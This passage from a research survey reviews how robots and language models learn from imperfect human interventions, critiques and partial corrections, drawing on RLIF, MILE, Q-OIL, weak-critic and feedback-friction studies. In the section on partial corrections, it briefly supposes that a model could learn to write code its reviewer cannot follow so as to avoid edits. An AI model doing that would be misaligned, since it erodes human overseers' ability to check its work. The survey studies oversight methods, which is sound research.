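RLIF finished far above the corrector on all three tasks. HG-DAgger finished below plain cloning on all three, so imitating this corrector was worse for the robot than having no corrector. With the strongest correctors, the difference between the methods was smaller. On the pen task, for example, RLIF succeeded 88% of the time and HG-DAgger 73%.

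The walking result is the clearest evidence that the timing of interventions conveys something. RLIF's score fell from 103 to 19 when the corrector intervened at random times. On the hopping task it still reached 75 with random timing, so some of its success there must have come from elsewhere. One likely source is the expert data each learner started with (50 recorded trajectories for hopping, 50 for the pen and 10 for walking). These results show what a weak corrector can add to a small stock of good demonstrations, but they don't show that a robot can learn a task from objections alone.

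In a much simpler test, Luo and colleagues did isolate the objections. A program had to cross a six-by-six grid along a particular route, and it found the best path using only the penalties for interventions. On a grid this small, the program could compute the value of every square exactly, so the test shows that the penalties are sufficient in principle.

The experimenters also varied the corrector's judgement on the walking task. The main results used a value function derived from an expert scoring about 110, slightly better than the reference expert. When they replaced it with one from an expert scoring 60, the robot taught by the weakest corrector scored 67 instead of 103. With one from an expert scoring 10, the robot scored 34, below the 44 that cloning achieved without interventions. A corrector with excellent acting skills and the worst judgement produced an average score of 79, though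 scores varied enormously between runs.

Poor judgement therefore did much more damage than poor skill. For a person whom the AI outperforms, these results matter most, and they are less encouraging than those in the table. In the walking test, the corrector could barely walk but could judge walking as well as the best available expert. That models a coach well, but not someone who no longer understands what the system is doing.

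Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. Within six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. The operator used a hand controller that makes precise movements awkward, so they may well have been worse at the tasks than the trained robot, but they could still easily see whether the peg had gone into the hole.

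### Learning from the absence of an intervention

RLIF gives a reward of 0 to every step that doesn't lead to an intervention. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) try to learn more from these steps. Someone who watches a robot and chooses not to take over presumably thinks it is doing well enough, or at least not badly enough to be worth the effort of stepping in.

Their model of this decision has three parts: the value of what the person would do, the value of what they expect the robot to do, and the cost c of intervening. The person has to rely on an expectation because they must decide before seeing the robot's next move. The probability of an intervention is

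Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. With c at 1, the person intervenes 84% of the time if their own action would be better by 2, and 16% of the time if the two actions are equally good. Inaction is therefore about five times as likely when the actions are equally good, so it is fairly strong evidence that the robot is on the right track.

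The method trains two neural networks together, one to estimate the person's policy and the other to estimate what the person believes the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık adjust both networks to predict when the person intervened, and also fit the first to the actions the person took. The robot then uses the first network as its own policy.

After ten rounds of one episode each, the simulated robot matched the success rate of the expert who intervened, and it later exceeded it. The test was as favourable to the method as possible, because the simulated expert decided when to intervene by the same formula that the learner assumed. In a trial with a real person, a robot arm learned to put an octagonal block through the right hole. It started with a policy that had been trained on 120 human demonstrations but could not complete the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded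 80% of the time, while robots trained by imitation methods on the same kind of data hardly improved.

Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the arm. Their model predicted these people's interventions better than either a standard neural network or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. This is some evidence that the formula describes real behaviour, at least on a task where people can see what is going wrong.

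MILE makes stronger assumptions about the person than RLIF does. It assumes that they choose actions according to the true values, with some noise, and that they can accurately predict what the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık list the second assumption as a limitation, but the first may be the bigger problem when the robot is better at the task. Someone who doesn't know what a fault would look like will not intervene, and the learner will treat this as approval.

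### When people step in

The rules in RLIF and MILE both make an intervention depend on the situation at that moment. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-OIL* with eight people who had experience operating robots by remote control. Each person supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers had trained a near-optimal policy for each task, so they could estimate how good every action was, whether the robot or the person had chosen it.

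The robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts an intervention when progress over a short window falls below a threshold, and tested it on data they had not used to tune it. The model anticipated 61% of real interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of single actions. Even so, only about 18% of the model's predicted interventions were real, so much of what makes a person step in remains unexplained.

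Late interventions are harder to learn from. If a robot grips a peg badly and the person takes over only after it has been stuck for several seconds, RLIF penalizes a step long after the mistake. Reinforcement learning can eventually trace the problem back to the grip, but this takes more data. In another test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task in the steps allowed. Luo and colleagues' success with a real arm shows that RLIF can work with human supervisors, so the failure may be due as much to the limit on steps as to a flaw in the method.

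The people's actions were also a poor guide. The researchers estimated that interventions took about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best possible actions would have, while people's demonstrations took only 1.9 times as many. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's planned action in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and the low end of that range is barely better than chance.

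The robots these people supervised were not experts, at least at first. By the end of training, though, the robots would have chosen different actions from the ones people had chosen in the same situations, and the researchers estimated that the robots' actions were at least as good. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this was often a difference of approach rather than a mistake by either side. For example, a person may steer the robot towards gripping an object from the left when it has already learned to grip it from the right, which looks like an objection even though nothing was wrong.

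The choice of simulated person also changed which learning method performed best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by how well they performed with real people, then with three kinds of simulated corrector. The corrector based on stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly. HG-DAgger ranked higher with the corrector based on single actions, which resembles the rule in RLIF. The sample was small, with six methods and four people, but the result is a good reason to be cautious about comparisons that use only simulated correctors.

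### Adding a separate measure of success

A learner does not need to trust its corrector as much if it has another way to measure how well it is doing. Several methods therefore combine corrections with a task reward, such as a point for each peg inserted. The reward makes the corrector's job easier, but it also limits what the results can show about human judgement. A system with a perfect measure of success could in principle learn without anyone's help, and corrections would only save it time.

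*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the reward is flawed as well as the corrections. A proxy reward is an approximate score, like one that penalises a car for crashing but ignores how slowly it drives. The corrector watches short clips of the system's behaviour and may replace one action in each clip with one they think is better. The system learns to value these replacements above the alternatives, but it also keeps learning from the proxy reward, which can outweigh a bad correction. Jiang and colleagues expect the two signals to fail in different situations, so each can make up for the other's errors.

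They tested this on a driving simulator and a set of Atari video games, using simulated correctors that commented on at most 1% of the system's steps. In a boxing game, the corrector scored 66. The system scored 2 when it learned from the proxy reward alone, 25 from the corrections alone with an HG-DAgger-style method, and 62 from both. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the system scored 1,275 with both, beating its corrector's 1,072. In the other six of the seven harder games, it finished below the corrector, though usually close.

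Jiang and colleagues also made the corrections worse by replacing some of the corrector's actions with random ones. Performance held up well as long as fewer than a quarter were random. This corrector still knew which steps needed correcting, so it had good judgement but poor skill, as in the main RLIF experiments. In a harder test on Atari games, they used weaker players as correctors, who chose poorly both what to correct and how. The system still overcame the bad advice in most cases.

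They then collected 500 corrections from real people on Pong and the driving task. In Pong, the combined method scored 7.8, while imitating the corrections alone scored −11.3. In the driving task, it crashed in 22% of episodes instead of 41% and drove slightly faster. Jiang and colleagues leave open what conditions the two signals must meet for the combination to work reliably. It would presumably fail if both had the same blind spot, which is quite possible when the same people write the reward and give the corrections.

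Another approach is to decide situation by situation how much to trust the person. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that when people guide a robot hanging up a decorative knot, they pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements vary widely when the task calls for precision. Their method tries to keep the robot's action within a certain distance of the average human action:

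distance ≤ κ·σ(s)

Here σ(s) is the standard deviation of people's actions in situation s, and κ is a constant. The robot has to stay close to people's actions where they are consistent, but can follow the task reward where they vary. On real robots, the method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading alternative needed.

This is a neat way to estimate reliability without ground truth, but it measures only consistency. It suits errors caused by clumsy remote control, because the clumsiness makes people's movements vary. If people have a consistent bias, such as a preference for familiar outputs, the method would make the robot follow them most closely where it should depart from them.

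Teegavarapu and colleagues treat interventions as suggestions about what to try. Their method gives the robot a small bonus, on top of the task reward, for the actions a person takes during an intervention. The bonus encourages the robot to explore those actions without requiring it to copy them. As the robot improves and people intervene less, what it learns depends less on the bonus and more on the task reward.

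A simple bonus would teach the robot to value the mistakes that had led people to step in, because reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, while the other includes only the task reward and is used for all predictions about the future. The bonus therefore raises the value of only the actions that receive it. When the researchers used a single estimate instead, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

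With real people supervising real and simulated robots, this method achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives and needed about 30% less human effort. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in half its attempts, while a robot trained by a similar method without the bonus never succeeded.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the skill of simulated correctors on three tasks. With perfect correctors, imitation worked about as well as their method, which treats corrections as suggestions. The method's advantage was greatest with the weakest correctors, who completed the tasks only 42 to 58% of the time. The robots sometimes became more capable than the people who taught them. *GAINS* (2026), a similar project on learning from inconsistent interventions, likewise reports that robots arranged boxes and straightened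 a rope in fewer steps than the human experts. In such cases the robot learns from the task reward, rather than from the person, that its own way is better.

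## Model experiments on written critiques without fixes

A robot may need many interventions before its behaviour changes, but a language model can revise its answer after a single objection. Even an objection that contains very little information can lead to a better answer if the model already has most of what it needs to find one.

Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers. Naming the right one conveys 10 bits of information, while saying that a particular answer is wrong conveys about 0.001 bits because it rules out one of the 1,024.

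Now suppose a model has already narrowed the question down to two main answers, giving the first a probability of 60% and the second 35%, with the other 5% spread over everything else. If a fully reliable corrector says that the first answer is wrong, the probability of the second rises to 35/40, or 87.5%, even if the corrector has never heard of the second answer. The same objection now conveys about 1.3 bits, because it removes the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

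A rejection is therefore more useful to a model that knows a lot about the question, provided the model's probabilities are roughly right and the corrector meets the break-even condition. With the earlier corrector, who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the probability of the second choice rises only to 58%.

Besides rejecting an answer, a written critique can give the model something to check. "You haven't considered negative numbers" does this even if the critic doesn't know what the model will find.

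### Weak critics and strong revisers

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose written critiques without fixes as a way for weak supervisors to oversee strong models. Even if a weak supervisor can't solve a problem or judge a complete answer, it might still notice a missing condition or incomplete reasoning. The critique doesn't have to be detailed, as long as it isn't misleading.

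The first experiments tested the idea without training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised its answer after reading the critique. In one pair, the strong model had 14 billion parameters and the weak one 3.8 billion. This pair worked on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A second pair, which reasoned at length before answering, worked on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

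When the strong model had one attempt at each question, critiques raised its accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval and from 71.7% to 75.0% on AIME. Only the IFEval gain is large. The others amount to about three of 198 GPQA Diamond questions and two of 60 AIME problems, so either could be chance. The AIME result is still of some interest because the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself, yet its critiques did not visibly lower the accuracy of a much better model.

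The gains look larger with more attempts. Jin and colleagues repeated the process up to 16 times per question and counted a question as solved if any of the final answers was right. On GPQA Diamond, the score after 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. But these questions have four options, and 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Anything that makes a model's answers more varied can raise this score, including critiques that only make it change its answer more often. A supervisor who doesn't know the correct answer also can't tell which of the 16 answers is right.

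To test whether critique quality mattered, Jin and colleagues took one critique per question and reused it for all the strong model's answers to that question. A "good" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "bad" critique had done the opposite. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Critiques | GPQA Diamond, 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | IFEval, 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
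|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 50.5 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| A new one for each answer | 52.0 | 77.3 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| One good critique, reused | 51.5 | 80.3 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 90.9 |
| One random critique, reused | 52.0 | 72.2 | 87.4 | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| One bad critique, reused | 51.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 6.6 points lower at four attempts with bad critiques than with no critique. Part of that loss probably comes from reusing critiques, since a random critique also lowered the score there, perhaps by making the answers more alike. Comparing bad critiques with random ones avoids this problem and puts the harm at about 4 points. The true harm may be larger, because for some questions no critique had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the "bad" critique must have been an ordinary one.

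On IFEval, even bad critiques beat no critique at every number of attempts, which suggests that much of the gain came from getting a second try at following the instructions. With one attempt, there is only one critique to choose from, according to the description of the method, so good and bad critiques should be the same, but their scores differ by 5.5 points.

### Does a second look do as well?

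Jin and colleagues compared revision after a critique with fresh answers to the same question. They didn't report what happened when the strong model revised its answer without a critique, so their results can't separate the effect of what the critic wrote from the effect of revising.

Other experiments suggest that models gain little from revising their own work unaided, at least on hard tasks. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied all of them. The models could revise their first answer up to four times, or stop earlier if they found nothing to improve.

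Between the first and fifth versions, changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth version, even though most of their answers still failed. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote about 70% less reasoning in later rounds than in the first, and mostly confirmed what it had already written. Between its second and third versions, it also spoiled more than twice as much work as it repaired.

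Lee and colleagues then showed two models the full checklist, without telling them which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth version, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from 4.7% to 48.2%. Both could evidently write much better answers once they knew what the answers had to contain. When the feedback included the unmet items, the scores rose further, to 94.7% for Gemini and 69.7% for Llama.

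Most of the improvement in Gemini's answers therefore came from giving it the standard, and a smaller part from telling it where it had fallen short. This is encouraging for someone who decides the goal, but less so when writing the standard takes expertise. The researchers had language models write most of these checklists from reference answers, then reviewed them by hand, so an item could reveal part of the solution. A person whom the AI outperforms might not be able to write such a list.

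Another experiment directly compared revision with and without feedback, and found that a strong model could do a great deal without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult user requests and had a second model insert errors in them. For example, it swapped a cause with its effect, or dropped the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. The second model also wrote feedback on each error at three levels of detail: how to fix it, what the problem was, or only that the answer was wrong.

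A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, repaired 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. These overall rates don't separate the levels of feedback, so they don't show how much a bare "this is wrong" helps.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted a single error in an answer that was probably sound before, and every answer in their main analysis was meant to contain one, so revision had an error to fix and little chance of making the answer worse. The models in *RefineBench* had to find faults in their own answers that they had already failed to avoid. A model that outperforms its critic is usually in the same position as the *RefineBench* models, so revision alone is unlikely to help it much. This makes it more plausible that the weak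 critics contributed something, though it doesn't replace the missing comparison.

### Training a model on a weak critic's comments

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to keep the benefit of critiques when no critic is present, since a model that needs a critique every time has not learned to avoid the error. In each round of training, the strong model writes eight answers to a question, the weak model critiques each one, and the strong model revises them. A filter then keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

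The remaining critiques become training data through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The teacher is the strong model with the critique in front of it, and the student is the same model without the critique. Both go through the original answer word by word, or more exactly token by token, and at each point they assign probabilities to what could come next. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

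loss = Σ KL(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If the critique makes the teacher less likely to continue with a faulty step, the student learns to avoid that step too. The revised answer serves only to test the critique, and the student never copies it.

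On IFEval, training raised the average accuracy of single answers from 61.6% to 68.7%, and almost all of that gain remained at the end. On 121 GPQA questions held back from training, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best of ten rounds but was only 39.3% after the last, a gain of little more than one question. Without the correct answers, a supervisor would not know which round to keep. Jin and colleagues also report that the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 70.3% to 76.9%, but that figure comes from the last round, not the earlier one that reached 42.7%.

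A more serious problem is that the filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so someone has to know the correct answer to every training question, and a weak overseer doesn't. Instructions like those in IFEval are an exception, because a program can often check whether an answer has the required length or format. Science questions require an answer key, which could be used to train the model directly. Jin and colleagues report no comparison with such training, so it is unclear whether the critiques add anything beyond the answer key.

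A critique can also pass the filter without improving the answer. If the first answer and the revision are both right, the critique passes the first test, and only the judgement of whether it was useful can exclude it. A supervisor without ground truth would have to rely on that judgement alone, and it may be no more reliable than the critic.

### Text feedback combined with a reward

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to use written critiques during training so that a model's first answers would improve later, when it received no critiques. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one number per answer, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A critique can explain what went wrong, and it takes less effort to write than a full solution.

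In their first method, also a form of self-distillation, the learner answers, reads a critique and answers again. The algorithm then trains it to give the second answer straight away, in response to the original question. It weights each second answer by

reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

If two of eight first answers were right, their average reward is 0.25. A correct second answer then has a weight of 0.75, which makes the learner more likely to give it, while an incorrect one has a weight of −0.25, which makes the learner less likely to give it.

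In the experiments, subtracting the average reward of the first answers worked better than the more usual method of subtracting the average reward of the second answers. With the usual method, the learner gets no signal if critiques make all eight second answers correct, because each reward then equals the average. With a 95% success rate after critiques, this would happen in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Subtracting the first-answer average avoids this problem.

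The second method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique from the question and its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This helps most when success is rare, because the learner can also learn from the critiques of its failed attempts. Song and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if only a share ε of attempts succeed, learning from the reward alone takes on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the right adjustment, or about a thousand attempts for a model that succeeds once in a thousand.

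The table shows the percentage accuracy of first answers for a learner with 8 billion parameters. "Critiques shown" means the learner read critiques before its second answers but was trained only to maximise reward.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, critiques shown | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
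| Shortest path on a grid | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Both methods beat the alternatives on every task in the table, by large margins on two of the three kinds of puzzle but by only a few points in mathematics. Merely showing the learner critiques made little difference to its first answers, except on the distance task. On the path puzzles, this approach raised second answers to 83.6% while first answers stayed at 38.4%, so the learner had become good at using a critique but not at answering without one.

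These results provide little evidence about weak critics, because the critic was a far stronger model than the learner, with 235 billion parameters, about 29 times as many. Its prompt contained no answer key, but it could often work out the answer, and some of the published critiques reveal it. One critique of a path puzzle lists the route square by square. Another, on a problem about sums of cubes, points out an addition error and gives the correct total. Such critiques are close to replacement corrections, and a critic that the learner outperforms could seldom write them.

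Other critiques did leave the learner to find the answer. In one of the logic puzzles, the learner had assumed without proof that one islander told the truth. The critique called this circular and suggested testing each assumption for contradictions, without saying who was lying. The learner's second answer was consistent with all five islanders' statements, but its written reasoning didn't derive that answer.

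Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. On the liar puzzles and MATH500, self-distillation then worked less well than it did with full critiques. The sentence gives the training algorithm no information that the reward doesn't already provide. It can help only by letting the learner try again knowing that its first answer failed, as in the example of the 60% answer.

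Both methods still need the reward. In self-distillation, it protects the learner from misleading critiques, since a wrong second answer gets a weight of zero or less. That protection depends on a reliable grader for every revision. A program can check answers to puzzles and mathematics problems, but for creative writing the researchers used a language model as the grader, so a high score there means only that this model rated the writing highly. In feedback modelling, the part that predicts critiques uses no reward. If the critic made the same mistake consistently, the learner would learn to repeat it in its own critiques, and only the separate reward would discourage it from acting on them.

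### When a correct critique doesn't help

Even a correct critique may fail to improve a model's answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under conditions that few human critics could match. A model tried to solve a problem and, whenever it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The simplest feedback was "The answer is wrong!" The best came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. The researchers masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback but left the intermediate steps visible.

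Explanations helped more than bare rejections. After the last round, the strongest of the three Llama models compared had solved about 47% of the 2024 AIME problems with bare rejections and 73% with explanations. On GPQA, the figures were about 86% and 96.5%. The process stopped as soon as an answer was right, so a model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Part of every gain therefore came from having more attempts.

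The 86% solved by the end is surprisingly low, because a model could solve every four-option question by its fourth attempt, without understanding any of them, if it never repeated a rejected option. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues observed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options after repeated feedback that these were wrong. Unlike the model in the example at the start of this section, real models don't always move to their second choice as soon as they learn that the first was wrong.

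With the best feedback, all the models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed and levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25% below that ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. The researchers then used another model to classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 had failed to solve. Depending on the task and the version, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to flaws in the feedback. Some of these percentages must rest on only a few problems, since the AIME set has 30.

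Jiang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, but the term covers two different failures. A model may fail to follow a critique that it could follow, or it may be unable to follow it. Inability seems a likely explanation for the results on their hardest task, multiplying five-digit numbers under an unfamiliar set of rules, where no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds. Similarly, in the experiments by Song and colleagues, one detailed critique raised the untrained learner's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3% but left its score on the path puzzles at 3.4%.

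Models were no more likely to keep a wrong answer when they were confident in it, when the question concerned a well-known subject or when the problem took more steps to solve, so none of these factors explains the resistance. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Performance improved somewhat when the researchers had the model generate 25 new answers, removed those it had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. This rules out the rejected answers, as a bare rejection should, but the models still didn't reach the ceiling.

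The results in *RefineBench* look much better than those in *Feedback Friction*. When feedback named the unmet checklist items, several models passed more than 95% of the problems by the fifth version, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. GPT-5 reached only 79.0%, although its first answers had been among the best, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 30.1%. The difference between the papers may come mostly from the feedback. An unmet item often nearly specifies what the answer should include, whereas Jiang and colleagues hid the final answer.

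Lee and colleagues also tested feedback that named only half of the items. The models generally fixed the problems the feedback mentioned but made little progress on the others. So someone who sees only the simpler faults in an answer may get a revision that fixes those and leaves the harder ones.

### When the critique is wrong

There is much less evidence on what happens when the critic is mistaken. Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only after wrong answers, and the main analysis by Don-Yehiya and colleagues used feedback on deliberately planted errors. In both cases, a model that accepted every objection would have done well. Jin and colleagues came closest to testing mistaken critiques when they reused bad ones. Their results show that a weak critic can lead a stronger model to abandon correct answers, but not how often this would happen with a critic who was frequently wrong. Jiang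 and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which misleading feedback led models into error.

This gap matters because the two failures need opposite remedies. Jiang and colleagues suggest training models to be more receptive to feedback. But if every critique in the training data follows a wrong answer, a model could learn to abandon its answer whenever someone objects. When the critic knows less than the model, this could do more harm than resisting feedback.

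Ordinary conversations contain mistaken objections, but their effects are hard to measure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 1,000 pieces of feedback from real exchanges between people and chatbots. They removed feedback that expressed only a personal wish, such as a user adding that a pasta recipe should be vegan, which left just under half of the set. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the remaining complaints when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. A smaller model resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

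These rates measure whether a revision did what the user asked, so a revision that followed a mistaken request would still count as a success. The measure was also unreliable, because a language model did the scoring and its agreement with human annotators on this material was only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the planted errors, where the truth was known, it was 0.81.

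Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are poor at judging which of two versions of an answer is better in the cases where it matters most, so comparing its answers before and after revision may not protect a model from bad critiques. They selected the cases in which the large model had repaired a planted error with feedback but not without it, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the repaired version only 54.6% of the time. On complaints from real conversations, it chose the revision that had addressed the complaint in only 34% of such cases.

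They also asked Gemini 3 Flash to compare pairs of revisions by the smaller model, only one of which fixed the error. It picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. A model thus also finds it harder to recognise improvements that it could not make on its own. If it accepted only critiques whose value it could confirm, it would reject some of the most useful ones.

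## Annotation experiments on corrections to part of an output

Feedback on a long output usually covers only part of it. A reviewer might change two functions in a program, or mark one step of a proof, and not comment on the rest. The unmarked parts are hard to interpret because the reviewer may have checked them and found them sound, skipped them, or read them without understanding them.

Suppose an AI writes a program of 100 functions, 10 of which are faulty. The reviewer understands only 30 of the functions. Three of those 30 are faulty, and she fixes all three. Of the 97 functions she leaves unmarked, she checked 27 and couldn't judge the other 70.

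A learner that treats silence as approval counts all 97 unmarked functions as correct, although 7 are faulty. Ignoring the unmarked functions would avoid those 7 mistakes but also discard 27 sound approvals. If the reviewer had listed the functions she checked, the learner could have used those 27 approvals and drawn no conclusion about the other 70.

Treating silence as approval can also change what the model writes. This reviewer edits 10% of the functions she understands and none of those she doesn't. A model could learn to avoid her edits by writing code she can't follow.

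Misra and colleagues describe imitation and preference training among the ways of learning from edits, and the two treat the unedited parts differently. A model trained to imitate the edited program learns all of it, including the 7 faults the reviewer missed. A model trained to prefer the edited program to the original learns mainly from the differences, because training rewards and penalizes the text the two programs share about equally.

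Even reviewers who inspect everything leave parts unmarked that another expert would object to. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two doctors reviewed every sentence of AI-written arguments about surgical questions. Both objected to 598 of the 2,383 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. So when one doctor left a sentence unmarked, the other objected to it about 15% of the time. Some of those objections may have been mistaken, but a learner that took either doctor's silence as approval would have been overconfident.

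### Learning only from explicit acceptance

A more cautious learner can treat uncorrected parts as approved only when the reviewer accepts the whole output. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) analyses such a learner. In each round, the learner shows an expert a prediction with c parts, and the expert either accepts the whole prediction or corrects one part that is wrong. The learner can infer that all c parts are right if the expert accepts the prediction, but after a correction it has learned only about the corrected part.

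The learner chooses any rule that agrees with all the feedback so far. Dasgupta and Luby prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that makes a mistake in at most a share ε of predictions within a number of rounds proportional to

(c/ε)·log(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of rules it could choose from. This holds no matter which mistakes the expert chooses to correct, but the choice can greatly affect the speed of learning.

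In one of the paper's examples, a learner has to find a pass mark between 0 and 1. The true mark is 0, so every item should pass, but the learner starts with a mark of 1 and fails them all. An expert sees four items with random scores and corrects one. The learner's pass mark falls to 0.8 on average if the expert corrects the item with the highest score, and to 0.2 if the expert corrects the one with the lowest. Correcting a single item chosen at random would lower it to 0.5 on average.

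Dasgupta and Luby point out that people tend to fix the biggest mistake, which is the least informative correction in this setting. An expert could learn to choose more informative ones. Someone the AI outperforms may not be able to, because they may notice only the biggest mistakes.

The guarantee also requires that the expert never accept a prediction containing a mistake. One wrong acceptance makes the true rule inconsistent with the feedback, so the learner permanently discards that rule. A reviewer who understands 30% of a program should therefore almost never accept the whole program, even if she objects to nothing in the part she understands.

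Corrections can be partial in another sense, when a teacher mentions only part of the rule that the learner broke. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) describes an agent that learns from such corrections and from a teacher's assent. For half of the rules in one experiment, the teacher mentioned only part of the rule. The experimenters made sure that any colour in those rules also appeared in a full correction, because the agent could not otherwise have learned that the colour existed.

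### One feature at a time

A correction can also change things that the corrector meant to leave alone. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may tilt the cup by accident. If the robot treats every change as intentional, it will learn to tilt the cup too.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of learning from such a push. In both, the robot first infers from the push which path the person wants. The first method then updates the weights of all features, each in proportion to how much the push changed that feature, as in coactive learning. The second updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The researchers scale the features so that their changes are comparable.

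If a push changes the cup's height by 0.4 and its tilt by 0.1, the second robot learns about height and ignores the tilt. If the push instead changes the tilt by 0.5, the robot learns about tilt, which the person changed by accident, and ignores the height, which the person meant to change.

A simulated person wanted a robot to carry coffee closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body too. They had to correct the robot in 5.2 time steps on average when it updated all its weights at once, and in 3.6 when it updated one at a time. When the person made no accidental changes, the two methods performed identically.

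Losey and colleagues then had twelve people correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup. In one task, the robot held the cup too high, and in the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both were wrong, the robot's final weights were closer to the right ones if it updated one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, updating one weight at a time kept the cup's angle closer to the ideal, but the robot learned less accurately how high to carry the cup.

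In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo earlier corrections. It did not significantly reduce the time or force they used to correct the robot.

Surprisingly, the method did worse at teaching height when height was the only thing to teach. This may be because the robot discarded a good change in height whenever a push happened to tilt the cup more. Losey and colleagues suggest that the method becomes more useful as teaching becomes more complex, but two tasks are not much evidence for that.

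*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes together, which should help when one push is meant to undo a side effect of another.

These methods deal with clumsy corrections, not ones that come from a lack of understanding. The experimenters decided what the robot should do and showed participants the desired path, so everyone knew what to correct. If someone deliberately lowers a cup because they don't know why the robot is holding it high, that mistake is the largest change, so the robot learns it.

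### Finding the first error

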